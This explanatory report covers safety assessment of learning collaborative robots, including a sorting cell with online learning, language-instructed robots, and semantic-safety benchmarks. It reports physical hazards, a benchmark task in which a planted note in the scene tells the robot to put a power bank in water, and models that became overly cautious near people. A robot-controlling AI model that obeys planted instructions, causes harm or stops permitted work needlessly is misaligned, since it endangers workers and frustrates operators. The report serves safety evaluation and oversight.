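| Method | Sorted by the arm alone, lamps on | Lamps off | Lamps back on | Recovered in the dark | Recovered after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule only | 79% | 53% | 49% | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted score | 87% | 76% | 39% | No | No |
| Game | 84% | 74% | 43% | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 77% | 91% | 58% | Yes | No |

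A single run per method can't separate the effect of the software from chance, so the simulated experiments are better evidence about speed of recovery. Rimawi simulated two disruptions, darkness and a malicious change to the images, and repeated each one 100 times per method. That makes 800 runs in total, although the thesis's abstract gives more than 800 for each method. In darkness, the disrupted period lasted 138 objects on average with the threshold rule alone, 122 with the weighted score, 118 with the game and 115 with reinforcement learning. The choice of method hardly mattered with the altered images, where all four averages were between 62 and 65.

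Repeated disruptions made forgetting worse. Rimawi divided the number of points at which the autonomous classification ratio was below the standard by the number at which it met the standard. With the threshold rule alone, the result rose from 0.35 in the first disrupted period to 1.6 in the third, when the cell was below its standard more than 60 per cent of the time. With reinforcement learning, it rose from 0.04 to 0.17.

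An assessor should worry about the 91 per cent, even though these results make reinforcement learning look like the best choice. The arm sorted more objects alone in the dark than with the lamps on, when the camera could detect the colours properly. The reward calculation may explain this. Rimawi multiplies the classifier's highest probabilities over a series of objects and divides by the number of objects, without including whether the blocks ended up in the right boxes. If the classifier gives a wrong box a probability of 0.9, the program gets the same reward as it would if the box were right.

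### Why the ratio doesn't measure safety

The autonomous classification ratio measures how often the arm sorts blocks without the worker's help. A classifier that assigned every block to the red box with a probability of 0.9 would have a ratio of 1. One that always asked the worker would have a ratio of 0, and its arm would never move to a box, so it would be unlikely to hurt anyone. A higher ratio means the arm moves more often next to the worker, which by itself increases the worker's exposure to the hazard.

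The 2024 version of the ratio is slightly closer to a measure of correctness, because the software counts an object as sorted alone only after the arm has finished, so the worker can step in if the choice is wrong. The algorithm in the thesis counts the object as soon as the probability reaches K. This may be why the thesis reports the worker's share of the actions in the dark as 47 per cent, while the 2024 paper reports 54 per cent for what appears to be the same run.

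A safety measure would count how often the arm moved to a wrong or unexpected box while the worker's hand was within its reach, and record the speed and any contact force. The cell already has a depth camera that tracks the worker's arms, and the simulator stores the correct box for every object, so much of this would be fairly easy to add.

In a separate two-hour test, the arm sorted 247 of 266 objects on its own, a rate of almost 1,000 movements per eight-hour shift. If 2 per cent of them went to the wrong box, and the worker's hand was near that box a tenth of the time, the arm would surprise the worker at close range about twice per shift. Limits on force and speed would have to prevent harm in those encounters. The ratio would still be useful as a warning that something in the cell has changed.

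### Robots that take instructions in ordinary language

The sorting cell's arm can only take a block to one of three boxes, however badly the cell learns. A robot that runs on a vision-language-action model isn't limited to a fixed list of actions. The model turns camera images and an instruction in words into commands for the robot's motors. Developers usually start with a model that has learned from large amounts of text and images, then train it on recordings of robots doing tasks, often under a person's remote control. As the robot works, the model repeatedly receives new images and produces the next short stretch of movement. It uses the same weights for every instruction, so engineers don't write a separate program for each task.

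*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model of this kind. When someone asks the humanoid robot Apollo 2 to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf, the robot walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it to the shelves and puts it in the bin. For longer tasks, a second model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, divides the work into steps and sends each one to the model that controls the motors. A smaller version can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, but a proper risk assessment of that robot would probably take much longer.

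That assessment would also be hard to start, because the assessor first has to set the limits of use. For a robot that accepts any instruction, a limit such as "household and workshop tasks" is too broad to test, while a list of 20 permitted tasks would exclude much of what the buyer paid for. The range of foreseeable misuse is just as broad, because it includes anything a visitor might ask for as a joke.

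The supplier's terms don't settle the question. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the information sheet for the reasoning model, forbids safety-critical uses of the company's robotics models, including settings where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Read literally, this rules out using them in most robot arms next to people, yet Parada presents the same family of models as a step towards robots that work alongside people. An integrator could argue that limits on speed and force prevent a malfunction from hurting anyone, but that argument holds only for collisions.

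### Harm without a collision

Suppose a worker who is cleaning with bleach asks a robot for a bottle of water, and the robot hands over an acidic descaler instead. The robot stays within every limit on distance, speed and force, but if the worker pours the descaler into the bleach, the mixture gives off chlorine gas. Keeping the robot farther away can't fix this, because a handover requires the two to be close.

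Handing over the wrong bottle is an error that comes from the learned component, not from the shared space, because a fenced robot could pass the same bottle through a hatch. Sharing the space mainly makes people less likely to read the label first, particularly if they have stopped checking a robot that is usually right. Other errors do depend on closeness, since a robot can hand someone a knife blade first, or put a hot pan into their hands, only if they are within reach.

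Developers call the ability to avoid such harm semantic safety, because it depends on what objects are and what they can do to people. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes it in terms of innumerable "long-tail" common-sense rules, each of which matters only rarely. Nobody can write them all as limits on position or speed, so researchers test whether models can judge such situations on their own.

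*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which asks models questions about pictures and written situations. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), some of the situations come from real injury reports, and the score is the share of yes-or-no answers that match human judgments of what is safe. The benchmark also tests "constitutions", written rules of safe behaviour that the model receives with its instructions. The researchers raised agreement with people from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent by automatically amending one set of generated rules, but about one answer in five still conflicted with human judgment.

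A second version, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, adds realistic images and videos in which a safe situation becomes unsafe. It tests three abilities:

- judging how likely and how severe an injury is
- obeying the limits of a particular robot, such as the heaviest load it may lift
- noticing in a video that danger is developing and when to intervene

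*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, reports that every major model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, broke the limits of the particular robot at least 30 per cent of the time. Developers have since replaced all three, so the figure is a poor guide to current models.

The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, accompanied Gemini Robotics ER 2 in July 2026. It tests whether a model that directs a robot refuses unsafe actions, recognises when a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new model did better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The model also stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and resumed work only once the area was clear.

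A successful halt in a demonstration is encouraging, but a safety function also needs a known failure rate and response time. In a different test, the model had to identify when something happened in a video, such as when a cup was full enough to stop pouring. It was right 91.3 per cent of the time, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. Hansen and Xu present this as a strong result, and it may well be for pouring coffee. But if the model were that late in noticing a person, a walking worker and a robot moving at one metre per second would get 2.5 metres closer together before it reacted. A conventional sensor should therefore still trigger the stop.

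*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes a similar gap in existing benchmarks, which don't measure the whole delay from danger to response on real robots. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), which compares 16 models, counts a decision as fully correct only if the response, the explanation of the risk and the next action are all right. This is sensible, since a model that stops for the wrong reason may not stop next time. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) tested eight vision-language-action models and reports a tension between safety and the ability to handle new situations, the ability that makes these models attractive.

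### The RoboRisk results

The most direct recent evidence comes from tests in which the models actually control a robot arm. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, built a benchmark called RoboRisk with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical arm. The tasks fall into five groups:

| What the robot has to do | Example | Simulated tasks | Physical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a harmful task | Someone asks it to put a phone in water | 29 | 3 |
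| Correct a risky plan | A laptop lies between a cup and its coaster | 21 | 4 |
| React to a surprise | A cat jumps into the basket where the robot is about to put a dumbbell | 15 | 2 |
| Ignore planted instructions | A note in the scene asks for a power bank to go in water | 12 | 2 |
| Remember earlier steps | Someone asks the robot to put a pan in their hands after it has been heating | 15 | 2 |

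A minimum distance or a force limit would not reliably prevent the harm in any of these examples. The harm rate is the share of all runs that were harmful, including near misses such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. The researchers also report how often the robot completed its task safely or, where appropriate, refused or stopped in time. Judged on harm rate alone, a robot that never did anything would score best.

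Zhu and colleagues tested six models: Grok 4.7, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and three GPT-6 models. Harm rates ranged from 9.06 to 76.92 per cent. GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip, and Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water. These models are far more capable than those in the 2025 ASIMOV tests, so greater general ability has evidently not removed the problem.

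The rates don't predict how often a robot would cause harm in ordinary work, because the researchers chose hazardous tasks. The highest rate equals ten out of 13, which suggests that it comes from the physical arm, where harm in one more task would add almost eight percentage points. Even so, a harm rate of 9 per cent on hazardous tasks is much too high for a robot that has to recognise such hazards without help.

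The researchers also found that some models became overly cautious when people were near the physical robot, although they had carried out similar tasks in simulation. Too much caution can be a problem even if it seems better than too little, because people tend to bypass a machine that keeps stopping for no reason. The change in behavior also means that simulated results may not show how a model will behave next to a real worker.

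### Keeping an approval valid

The simplest option is to test the model and then freeze it by switching off learning. In the sorting cell, the worker would have to sort every new kind of object by hand until engineers retrained the classifier. A frozen classifier also can't adapt when a lamp fails, so it may keep requesting help or, worse, keep acting on bad estimates. Rimawi and colleagues describe a milder version, in which managers suspend updates only during a disruption. This makes a second drop after the repair less likely, but the cell then depends on its support software until the disruption ends.

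Freezing is less effective for a robot that takes instructions, because a model with fixed weights can still receive new requests. The buyer may also be unable to freeze the model. Gemini Robotics ER 2 is available over the internet, and Zhu and colleagues describe two services from October 2026, the Dream API and PokeBot's RoboAPI, that can control previously unseen robots. An integrator who relies on such a service needs the supplier to commit to keeping the approved version available and announcing any change.

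An alternative is to let the model learn but limit what its learning can affect. In the sorting cell, the arm needs only three movements, one for each box. An assessor can test all three with a measuring device placed where the worker's hand might be. The results will hold whatever the classifier learns, as long as conventional safety functions fix the arm's path, speed and force. Because the assessor has to assume that any of the three movements may occur at any moment, the arm must always move slowly enough for the worst case. If it has to slow from 1 metre per second to 0.3 near the edge of a box, that stretch will take more than three times as long on every trip.

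For a robot that takes instructions, it's often easier to limit the objects it can reach than the wording it can accept. If it can reach only sealed cartons of known weight, it can't hand anyone an open bottle of acid or a hot pan, even if it misinterprets the request. The buyer loses some of the flexibility that justified the purchase, but that seems reasonable for a first installation. The integrator can add objects later and assess each one.

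Retesting after every update is impractical if the system learns one example at a time. At the two-hour test's rate of 133 objects an hour, a cell that needed help as often as this one did in the dark would update about 71 times an hour. A more practical approach is to let a copy of the classifier learn during the shift, test the copy overnight, and install it only if it passes. The test should include images taken in normal light as well as in the dark, so that a copy that can no longer recognise lit blocks will fail. If a copy makes no mistakes on 300 images, the usual statistical rule supports an error rate below 1 per cent for images of that kind.

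Overnight testing delays everything the cell learns by a day, and someone has to keep the images up to date. If engineers adjust the model again and again until it passes on the same 300 images, passing gradually becomes less meaningful. For a vision-language-action model, the tests must also cover movement, since a new version may take a different path for an old task. European law adds requirements for safety functions with self-evolving behaviour, so the records of these tests will matter later.

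Engineers could address forgetting more easily by saving the classifier's weights before a disruption and reloading them after the repair, which would probably have prevented most of the second drop in Bolzano. Rimawi proposes a more ambitious version as future work, with several models for different conditions and another to detect which conditions apply. The cell could then switch models by itself, but switching to the wrong one would be a new source of unexpected movements.

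The remaining option is to monitor the system and fall back to something safer when it leaves the tested conditions. The autonomous classification ratio is a slow monitor because it reaches zero only after the worker has handled five objects in a row, which takes more than two minutes at the rate above. It may not fall at all if the classifier assigns high confidence to wrong answers. Rimawi acknowledges that the monitoring missed some drops in performance. A simple light sensor above the belt would detect a failed lamp almost at once. The cell could then leave all sorting to the worker until someone replaced the lamp, though this would take more staff time.

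Zhu and colleagues developed LEASH, a safeguard for robots that take instructions. A separate model reviews the instruction before the robot starts, each action before it begins, and critical operations such as opening the gripper or pouring. Each time, it uses the current camera images to give a safety score, and the robot may proceed only if the score exceeds a threshold. With a general-purpose model, each review took about 20 seconds, which adds over three minutes to a task with ten or more reviews. The researchers therefore switched to faster models that only give scores or choose between set answers.

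LEASH reduced harm for all six models, and four of them caused none on the physical arm. But 13 tasks without harm are still compatible with a true harm rate of about 20 per cent on tasks of that kind. The reviewing model relies on the same cameras and written safety rules as the model it checks, so neither can identify the contents of an unlabelled bottle. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier, but combining layers helps only if their holes are in different places.

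A fallback also needs a safe action for the robot to take. The sorting arm can usually stop and leave the block to the worker, but a robot that has just lifted a hot pan over someone's hands shouldn't stop there. Before the robot handles any pans, the integrator has to provide a heat-resistant surface within its reach and a tested way of moving the pan there.

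## Accounting for how people behave around the machine

Even a well-tested fallback depends on what the person nearby does. They might reach for the hot pan just as the robot moves to put it aside. A safety argument usually relies on assumptions about people. The distance formula uses an assumed speed for their movements, online learning treats their corrections as right, and integrators often count on them to notice when something goes wrong. The assessor has to check these assumptions as well as those about the machine.

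### How fast people move

The distance formula usually uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, which appears in ISO 13855, a standard for positioning light curtains and other safeguards. ISO (2010) describes the standard's approach speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience", which is a weaker claim than saying they are measured maximums. The 2010 edition does not cover running, jumping or falling. A new edition replaced it in 2024, but *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) still uses 1.6 metres per second for walking, along with 2.0 for a reaching hand or arm.

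In the earlier laser scanner example, the person could approach for 0.4 seconds before the arm stopped, and the protective distance was 1.05 metres. At a workbench, using the hand speed instead of the walking speed raises that distance to 1.21 metres. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.2 metres in those 0.4 seconds, 56 centimetres more than the formula allows for a walker.

Hands do not move at a constant speed either. *Invariant properties of upper limb movement trajectory control* reports that the hand's peak speed rises with the distance to the target, and that it is higher when people get no visual feedback. The measurements fit a model in which the hand speeds up and slows down as smoothly as possible. For a reach of length D that takes time T, the model gives a peak speed of

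v_peak = 1.875 × D/T

A half-metre reach in half a second therefore peaks at about 1.9 metres per second. If the worker also leans forward, so that the hand travels 0.8 metres in 0.6 seconds, the peak is 2.5 metres per second. In the fastest 0.4 seconds of that movement, the hand covers 74 centimetres. The walking speed allows for only 64 centimetres in that time and the hand speed for 80, so the hand speed is just sufficient in this example. An assessor should use the hand speed wherever people reach from where they stand, and measure real workers if the job involves long or hurried reaches.

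Some controllers leave little room for error in this assumption. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes formal methods that let a robot keep working when a person is only about 0.2 metres away, as long as it continuously measures the person's pose. A hand moving at 2 metres per second covers that distance in a tenth of a second.

### Predicting the next second

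Engineers could shorten these distances if they knew where a person was about to move. Motion predictors take the recent positions of a person's joints and estimate the next ones, usually up to a second ahead. Researchers score them by the distance between each predicted joint and its true position, averaged over all joints. Liu, Lin and Cui (2026), in *Adaptive Interaction Network for Human Motion Prediction During Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested a predictor that also takes the robot's movements into account. Its average errors on three sets of recordings were:

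| Setting | After 80–100 ms | After 400 ms | After 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen work with a robot arm | 6 mm | 21 mm | 47 mm |
| Factory assembly with a robot arm | 13 mm | 46 mm | 79 mm |
| Encounters with a four-legged robot | 5 mm | 29 mm | 100 mm |

Liu and colleagues suggest that more accurate prediction could permit tighter safety margins, but the predictor's average error of 46 millimetres after 400 milliseconds can't be compared directly with the 64 centimetres that the distance formula allows for the same period. The formula is meant to cover the fastest normal approach, while the average includes all the moments when the person hardly moved.

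The score also averages the error across all the joints. In the factory recordings, the operators mostly moved their arms and kept their hips almost still. If 11 of the 15 recorded joints are off by 50 millimetres after one second, the other four, perhaps the elbows and wrists, must be off by almost 160 millimetres for the overall average to be 79 millimetres. The elbows and wrists are the joints most likely to touch the robot. The test recordings also came from only four of the 20 operators. In the recordings with the four-legged robot, errors were larger for abrupt actions such as walking into it.

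*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) compares several motion predictors on recordings of people who were not working with a robot. A simple baseline, which assumes that the person holds their last pose, had an average error of 88 millimetres after 400 milliseconds. The best predictor reduced this error by about a third, to 57 millimetres.

Using such predictions to shorten the protective distance is much riskier than using them to plan the arm's route. The assessor would need to know how often a hand ends up farther from its predicted position than the margin allows, and can't work that out from the averages above.

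### Trusting the machine too much or too little

People who trust a machine too much stop checking it, or lean into its path because it has always stopped before. A worker who trusts it too little may hover over the controls, take over blocks the arm would have sorted correctly, or disable a function that seems unreliable. The assessor looks at whether people rely on the machine in situations where it works and stay careful where it doesn't.

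*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes one of the best-known experiments on excessive trust. A mobile robot led 26 participants to a meeting room, guiding half of them badly on the way. The researchers then staged a fire alarm with smoke, and all 26 followed the robot instead of leaving the way they had come in. An emergency in an unfamiliar building is very different from a shift at a conveyor belt, but the result is a reason not to assume that people who have seen a robot fail will be more careful afterwards.

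People at work often get little information about how well a model performs. In three randomised experiments with decision aids, reported in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found that participants without this information relied on the model more if it agreed with them when they felt confident. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it can mislead. In the sorting cell, a worker who sees the arm handle a thousand bright red blocks correctly may conclude that it also recognises dark blue ones under a failing lamp. The effect of agreement changed once participants learned how accurate the model was overall, so showing workers the cell's recent error rate would probably help, although a single figure for all blocks could still hide errors on the dark blue ones.

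Later work on robots that learn from people has paid little attention to trust. Only one of the 20 studies that Coroiu and colleagues reviewed measured it. In their own virtual reality experiment, prompted feedback was the poorer guide to how safe people felt. After every third crate, the system asked 21 participants whether a humanoid robot had kept enough distance from others, while another 23 chose when to give feedback. The prompted group gave about nine answers each, compared with five in the other group, but 93 per cent of the prompted answers were positive, compared with 78 per cent of the others. The researchers suggest that the prompts, which came as a task was finished, may have encouraged favourable answers. They excluded four of the 48 people who completed the session for giving no feedback, but such people would be among the most important to study if a system's safety depended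 on feedback.

A robot can also startle people who trust it. Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021), in *Expectable Motion Unit*, had 29 people answer a quiz on a tablet while a robot arm moved nearby. The arm then approached at either 0.25 metres per second or up to 1 metre per second, and stopped between 0 and 25 centimetres from the tablet. The first approach, which nobody expected, caused by far the most signs of startle and surprise. A worker who jerks a hand away from the arm may knock that hand against something else, and the distance formula doesn't distinguish intentional movements from unintentional ones.

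The researchers used the results to make the arm slow down as it came closer, aiming to keep such reactions below 15 per cent, and tested this on 11 more people. It worked well at distances of 10 centimetres or more. At the closest position, the arm moved at only 0.03 metres per second, yet one observer counted reactions in 25 per cent of approaches and the other in 50 per cent. The researchers counted five of the six distances as successes, although one observer recorded reactions in 19 per cent of approaches at 5 centimetres. The observers also counted signs such as raised eyebrows, so the share of people who made a dangerous movement was probably lower. The most practical lesson is to let new workers see every movement of the arm from a safe distance before they work within its reach.

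### How worker and robot change each other

Adigun and colleagues point out that as people come to rely on a learned component's decisions, the inputs that matter to it can also change. Data from before deployment then no longer reflect how people behave.

Suppose engineers record two weeks of work and find that the worker's hand is within half a metre of the arm 2 per cent of the time. They use this figure to estimate how often a wrong movement will occur close to the hand. Six months later, the worker has learned that the arm is reliable and has a hand that close 10 per cent of the time. The estimate is now a fifth of what it should be, even if neither the arm nor the classifier has changed.

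Methods that set up a safety system from recordings of people are particularly exposed to this. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) tracks people in a robot cell, builds a map of where they spend their time, and uses it to propose new zones. The robot stops if the person is closer than a distance d₀ and runs at full speed if they are farther away than d₁. In between, its speed is scaled by a factor that rises in a straight line:

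s(d) = (d − d₀)/(d₁ − d₀)

With d₀ at 0.6 metres and d₁ at 1.6, a person standing 1.1 metres away slows the arm to half speed. If engineers move both boundaries 0.3 metres closer to the robot, the arm runs at 80 per cent of full speed with the person in the same place. Some workers will step back from the faster arm, while others will find they can stand closer without stopping it. The map describes how people behaved around the old zones, so the engineers should record a new one after the change. They should never treat a place as empty just because nobody stood there before.

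Motion prediction has a similar weakness. Tian, Zheng and Liang point out in *PrediFlow* (2025) that research on predicting a range of possible movements typically ignores the robot's influence on the person. But including the robot's movements does not always improve predictions. In the factory recordings that Liu and colleagues used, it reduced their own predictor's error after one second from 81 to 79 millimetres, but raised another predictor's error from 88 to 120.

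Faroni and colleagues made a simpler assumption for their box-choosing arm, that the robot's choices don't affect how the person behaves. They collected the training data while the arm was choosing boxes at random. The arm still cut the time per task by a quarter once it stopped choosing at random, so any adaptation by the person evidently did not spoil the predictions in that experiment. Over several months, a worker might learn which boxes the arm tends to choose and rearrange the work around it, and the model would then need new training data.

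An assessor can deal with adaptation by treating the early recordings as provisional and repeating the measurements after a week, a month and six months, and whenever the robot's speed, the zones or the staff change. The cell could also record how often people enter each zone and alert an engineer if the rates move outside the range the risk assessment covered.

### Stress and workload

A robot that never touches anyone can still make people tense or tired, which may affect their attention and how they move. *Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which working one metre from the robot raised signs of stress in the skin's electrical activity, while working 1.5 or 2 metres away seemed to reduce those signs. In other experiments in the review, people showed more physiological signs of stress when the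 arm moved at one metre per second. Stress fell when operators could change the robot's speed or when the robot adapted its speed to their stress. It was highest when the robot set its pace solely to make people more productive.

Controlling a robot's speed need not reduce output. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration and Future Perspectives* (2025) describes an assembly task in which the robot matched its speed to the worker's. This lowered stress, measured from the heart's electrical activity, and kept production high.

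A larger recent experiment found no such effect on workload. In *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction*, Lopez, Aycard and colleagues (2026) had 111 people work with an arm that either sped up or slowed down to avoid them, at a short or long distance. Participants then completed the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task was. Average scores for the four combinations lay between 2.38 and 2.56, and neither speed nor distance had a significant effect. The participants were non-experts with an average age of 25 who tried each behaviour briefly, so the result is weak evidence about an eight-hour shift. People can also show physical signs of stress without rating a task as demanding.

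Participants did rate an arm that slowed down during avoidance as more hesitant, fragile and weak than one that sped up. This is a problem for safety, because speed and separation monitoring requires the arm to slow down near people. A designer who speeds up the arm to make it look more confident also makes any collision worse. It would be better to have the arm turn away early and smoothly, so that it rarely has to brake hard beside anyone.

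The evidence on trust is just as mixed. *Exploring psychophysiological methods for human-robot collaboration in construction* (2025) cites research in which people trusted a robot more when it was faster and closer, even though other work linked speed and closeness to stronger emotional arousal. But the review of personalisation reports greater trust when risk and proximity were low. An assessor therefore shouldn't treat a worker's calm or nervousness as evidence of how safe the machine is. Stress still matters for the workers' own sake, and because a tense person may react more strongly to a surprise.

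### Whether the team beats its members

Many safety arguments assume that a person and a machine will catch each other's errors. The largest test of that idea, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined the results of 106 experiments on screen-based work. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came mainly in tasks where people made decisions, and results were better when the task was to create something. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

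Having a worker check the classifier's choices can make the sorting cell less accurate. Suppose the classifier picks the wrong box for 2 per cent of blocks, and a worker who watches every block catches 70 per cent of those errors but wrongly overrules 1 per cent of the correct choices. The worker misses errors on 0.6 per cent of all blocks and adds errors on another 0.98 per cent, so the team gets about 1.6 per cent wrong, slightly better than the classifier alone. If the classifier improves until it errs on only 1 per cent, the team with the same worker gets about 1.3 per cent wrong, and the cell would sort more accurately without the checks.

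More recent work has found benefits from pairing people with AI. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) reports a field experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, in which individuals with AI did as well on product ideas as two-person teams without it. The experiment did not include AI working alone, so it can't show whether the people improved on the AI. None of this work put anyone within reach of a moving robot arm, where a person also has to judge when it is safe to intervene. These studies are still a good reason to measure how well a worker and a robot perform together instead of inferring this from their separate scores.

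### Auditing the human assumptions

The assessor can start by going through the safety argument and writing down every sentence that is true only if somebody behaves in a certain way. Words such as "trained", "attentive" and "will notice" usually mark the place. Each assumption then needs a test, or a technical measure that makes it unnecessary. For the sorting cell, part of the list might look like this:

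| Assumption about people | How to test it | What could reduce the reliance on it |
|---|---|---|
| Hands approach no faster than 2 metres per second | Record reaches during hurried work, including grabs for falling blocks | Limits on the arm's speed and force |
| The worker knows where the arm will go next | Ask for a prediction before some of the movements | A light on the chosen box before the arm moves |
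| The worker puts blocks in the right boxes | Mix in blocks whose colour has been measured | Testing each update before it reaches the arm |
| The worker leaves the safeguards alone | Inspect them without warning and compare stop records | Fewer needless stops, and switches that are hard to bypass |

The choice of participants matters as much as the test. Engineers who built the cell know what it will do, and volunteers from a research institute may be younger or more comfortable with technology than factory staff. The tests should include new and experienced workers, people of different heights, temporary staff, and people at the end of a night shift. For this cell, they should also include people with red-green colour blindness, which affects roughly one in 12 men of northern European descent. Such a worker might teach the classifier wrong answers without being careless. Even if 30 people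 all behave as assumed, the usual statistical rule supports only the claim that fewer than 10 per cent of similar people would behave differently.

The assumption that the worker will correct the cell's mistakes deserves the closest look. To prevent a wrong movement, the worker has to be looking at the block, recognise that the arm is heading for the wrong box, and act before it arrives. If the box is 0.6 metres away and the arm moves at half a metre per second, the worker has 1.2 seconds. Suppose the worker is looking 80 per cent of the time, recognises 95 per cent of the errors they see, and reacts in time to 70 per cent of those. They would then stop about 53 per cent of wrong movements, so with 20 wrong movements per shift, about nine would go ahead. Correcting the arm can also create the hazard it is supposed to prevent, because a worker who grabs the block or reaches for the box puts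 a hand in the arm's path.

To test the rule, engineers could make the arm choose the wrong box on purpose, at a speed and force that can't hurt anyone, and record how often the worker intervenes in time. These deliberate errors have to be rare, because if the arm suddenly errs every few minutes, people will watch it more closely than they would in normal work. The engineers should test many workers and repeat the test after several months, when they have become used to the cell.

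Good results still wouldn't make the worker a substitute for a safety function. If workers caught 99 per cent of the 20 wrong movements per shift, one would go uncorrected every 40 hours on average. Even if the worker's hand was near the wrong box only a tenth of the time, that would be one surprise at close range every 400 hours. Performance level d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. The comparison is harsh because most such surprises would end without contact, but 2,499 out of every 2,500 would have to be harmless to meet that limit.

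The assessor should therefore remove the rule from the argument about injury. Limits on speed and force, along with soft-sided boxes, can replace it. A button within the worker's reach can cancel a movement, so the worker doesn't need to reach past the arm. Workers would still correct mistakes to keep the blocks sorted and to train the classifier, but a missed mistake would only leave a blue block among the red ones.

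## Making the safety case and meeting the law

Once the assessor stops relying on workers to correct the arm, the argument about injury depends on speeds, forces, distances and tests. The results are in separate reports that each cover only part of the cell, so the assessor has to combine them into one argument that other people can check. The law determines who must supply the evidence and whether an outside body has to examine it.

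### A safety case for the sorting cell

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, arguments and assumptions. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the arm never presses on a trapped hand with more than 140 newtons for longer than half a second". The evidence might be readings from a measuring device at each box. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, in this case that the engineers measured in the worst places and that a safety function keeps the arm from moving faster than it did in the test. An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving, for example that nobody fits a heavier gripper.

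The published work on CORAL doesn't include a safety case, so the one below is an illustration for a factory version of the cell. It uses the arm from the earlier examples, with an effective mass of 12 kilograms, and adds a laser scanner that limits the arm to 0.25 metres per second whenever someone is near.

- Top claim: the arm will not injure a trained adult who sorts red, green and blue blocks with it in this room.
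  - Distance: the arm exceeds 0.25 metres per second only when nobody can reach it.
    - Evidence: measured braking times, the scanner's certificate, and a protective distance calculated with a hand speed of 2 metres per second.
    - Weakest link: a worker who leans over the scanner's beam, so that a hand arrives before the scanner detects the legs.
  - Contact: at 0.25 metres per second, the arm stays within the limits on force and pressure.
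    - Evidence: measurements at every box, both for a hand that can move away and for one that is trapped.
    - Weakest link: a worker's head close to the boxes.
  - Detection: no learned component can delay or cancel a slowdown.
    - Evidence: the wiring diagram, and trials in which engineers make the cameras report an empty room while someone approaches.
    - Weakest link: a shared part, such as a power supply, whose failure affects both the scanner and the controller.
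  - Learning: whatever the classifier learns, the arm can make only the three movements that the engineers tested.
    - Evidence: locked paths, and a trial in which a random choice of box replaces the classifier.
    - Weakest link: a later change to the paths, such as a fourth box.
  - People: nobody has to notice or correct an error to stay unhurt, and nobody has much reason to bypass the scanner.
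    - Evidence: recordings of normal work after a week, a month and six months, and unannounced inspections.
    - Weakest link: habits that develop after the last recording.

The safety case is probably weakest on contact with the worker's head. At 0.25 metres per second, the contact formula gives 52 newtons for a free hand and 237 for a trapped one, both below the limit of 280 for the first half-second. ISO's 2016 specification gives the skull and forehead an effective mass of 4.4 kilograms and a stiffness of 150 newtons per millimetre, twice that of a hand. At the same speed, the arm would therefore hit a worker's forehead with about 174 newtons, above the limit of 130. Slowing the arm to 0.18 metres per second would reduce the force to about 125 newtons, just below the limit, but integrators are supposed to prevent contact with the head anyway. A transparent screen above the boxes, with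 room for hands underneath, would be better. The case would then need evidence that workers of any height can do the job without putting their heads under the screen.

Confidence in the top claim should also be lower than confidence in each part. If an assessor is 95 per cent sure of each of the five claims, and the doubts are unrelated, they should be only 77 per cent sure that all five are true. The claims about distance, contact and learning also rely on the same speed limit, so one fault in that safety function could undermine all three.

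### An argument that fails

Suppose a supplier offers a much shorter case, arguing that the arm moves safely at least 99.5 per cent of the time because the classifier chose the right box for 99.5 per cent of 10,000 test blocks and the arm always goes to the box the classifier chooses.

Even if the evidence is good, the conclusion doesn't follow, because an arm that moves to the right box can still hit a hand on the way. In a shift with 1,000 movements, 995 would go to the right box and five to the wrong one. Suppose the worker's hand is in the way of one in 200 correct movements and, because wrong movements come as a surprise, one in ten wrong ones. The arm would then meet a hand about five times per shift during correct movements and once every two shifts during wrong ones. A perfect classifier would prevent only about 9 per cent of these encounters.

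A classifier that chose boxes at random would misplace two-thirds of the blocks, but an arm with suitable limits on speed and force still wouldn't injure anyone. Accuracy is evidence for claims about output and about how often the arm surprises people. A claim about injury also needs evidence about where people's hands are and what happens when the arm touches them.

### Confirmation bias

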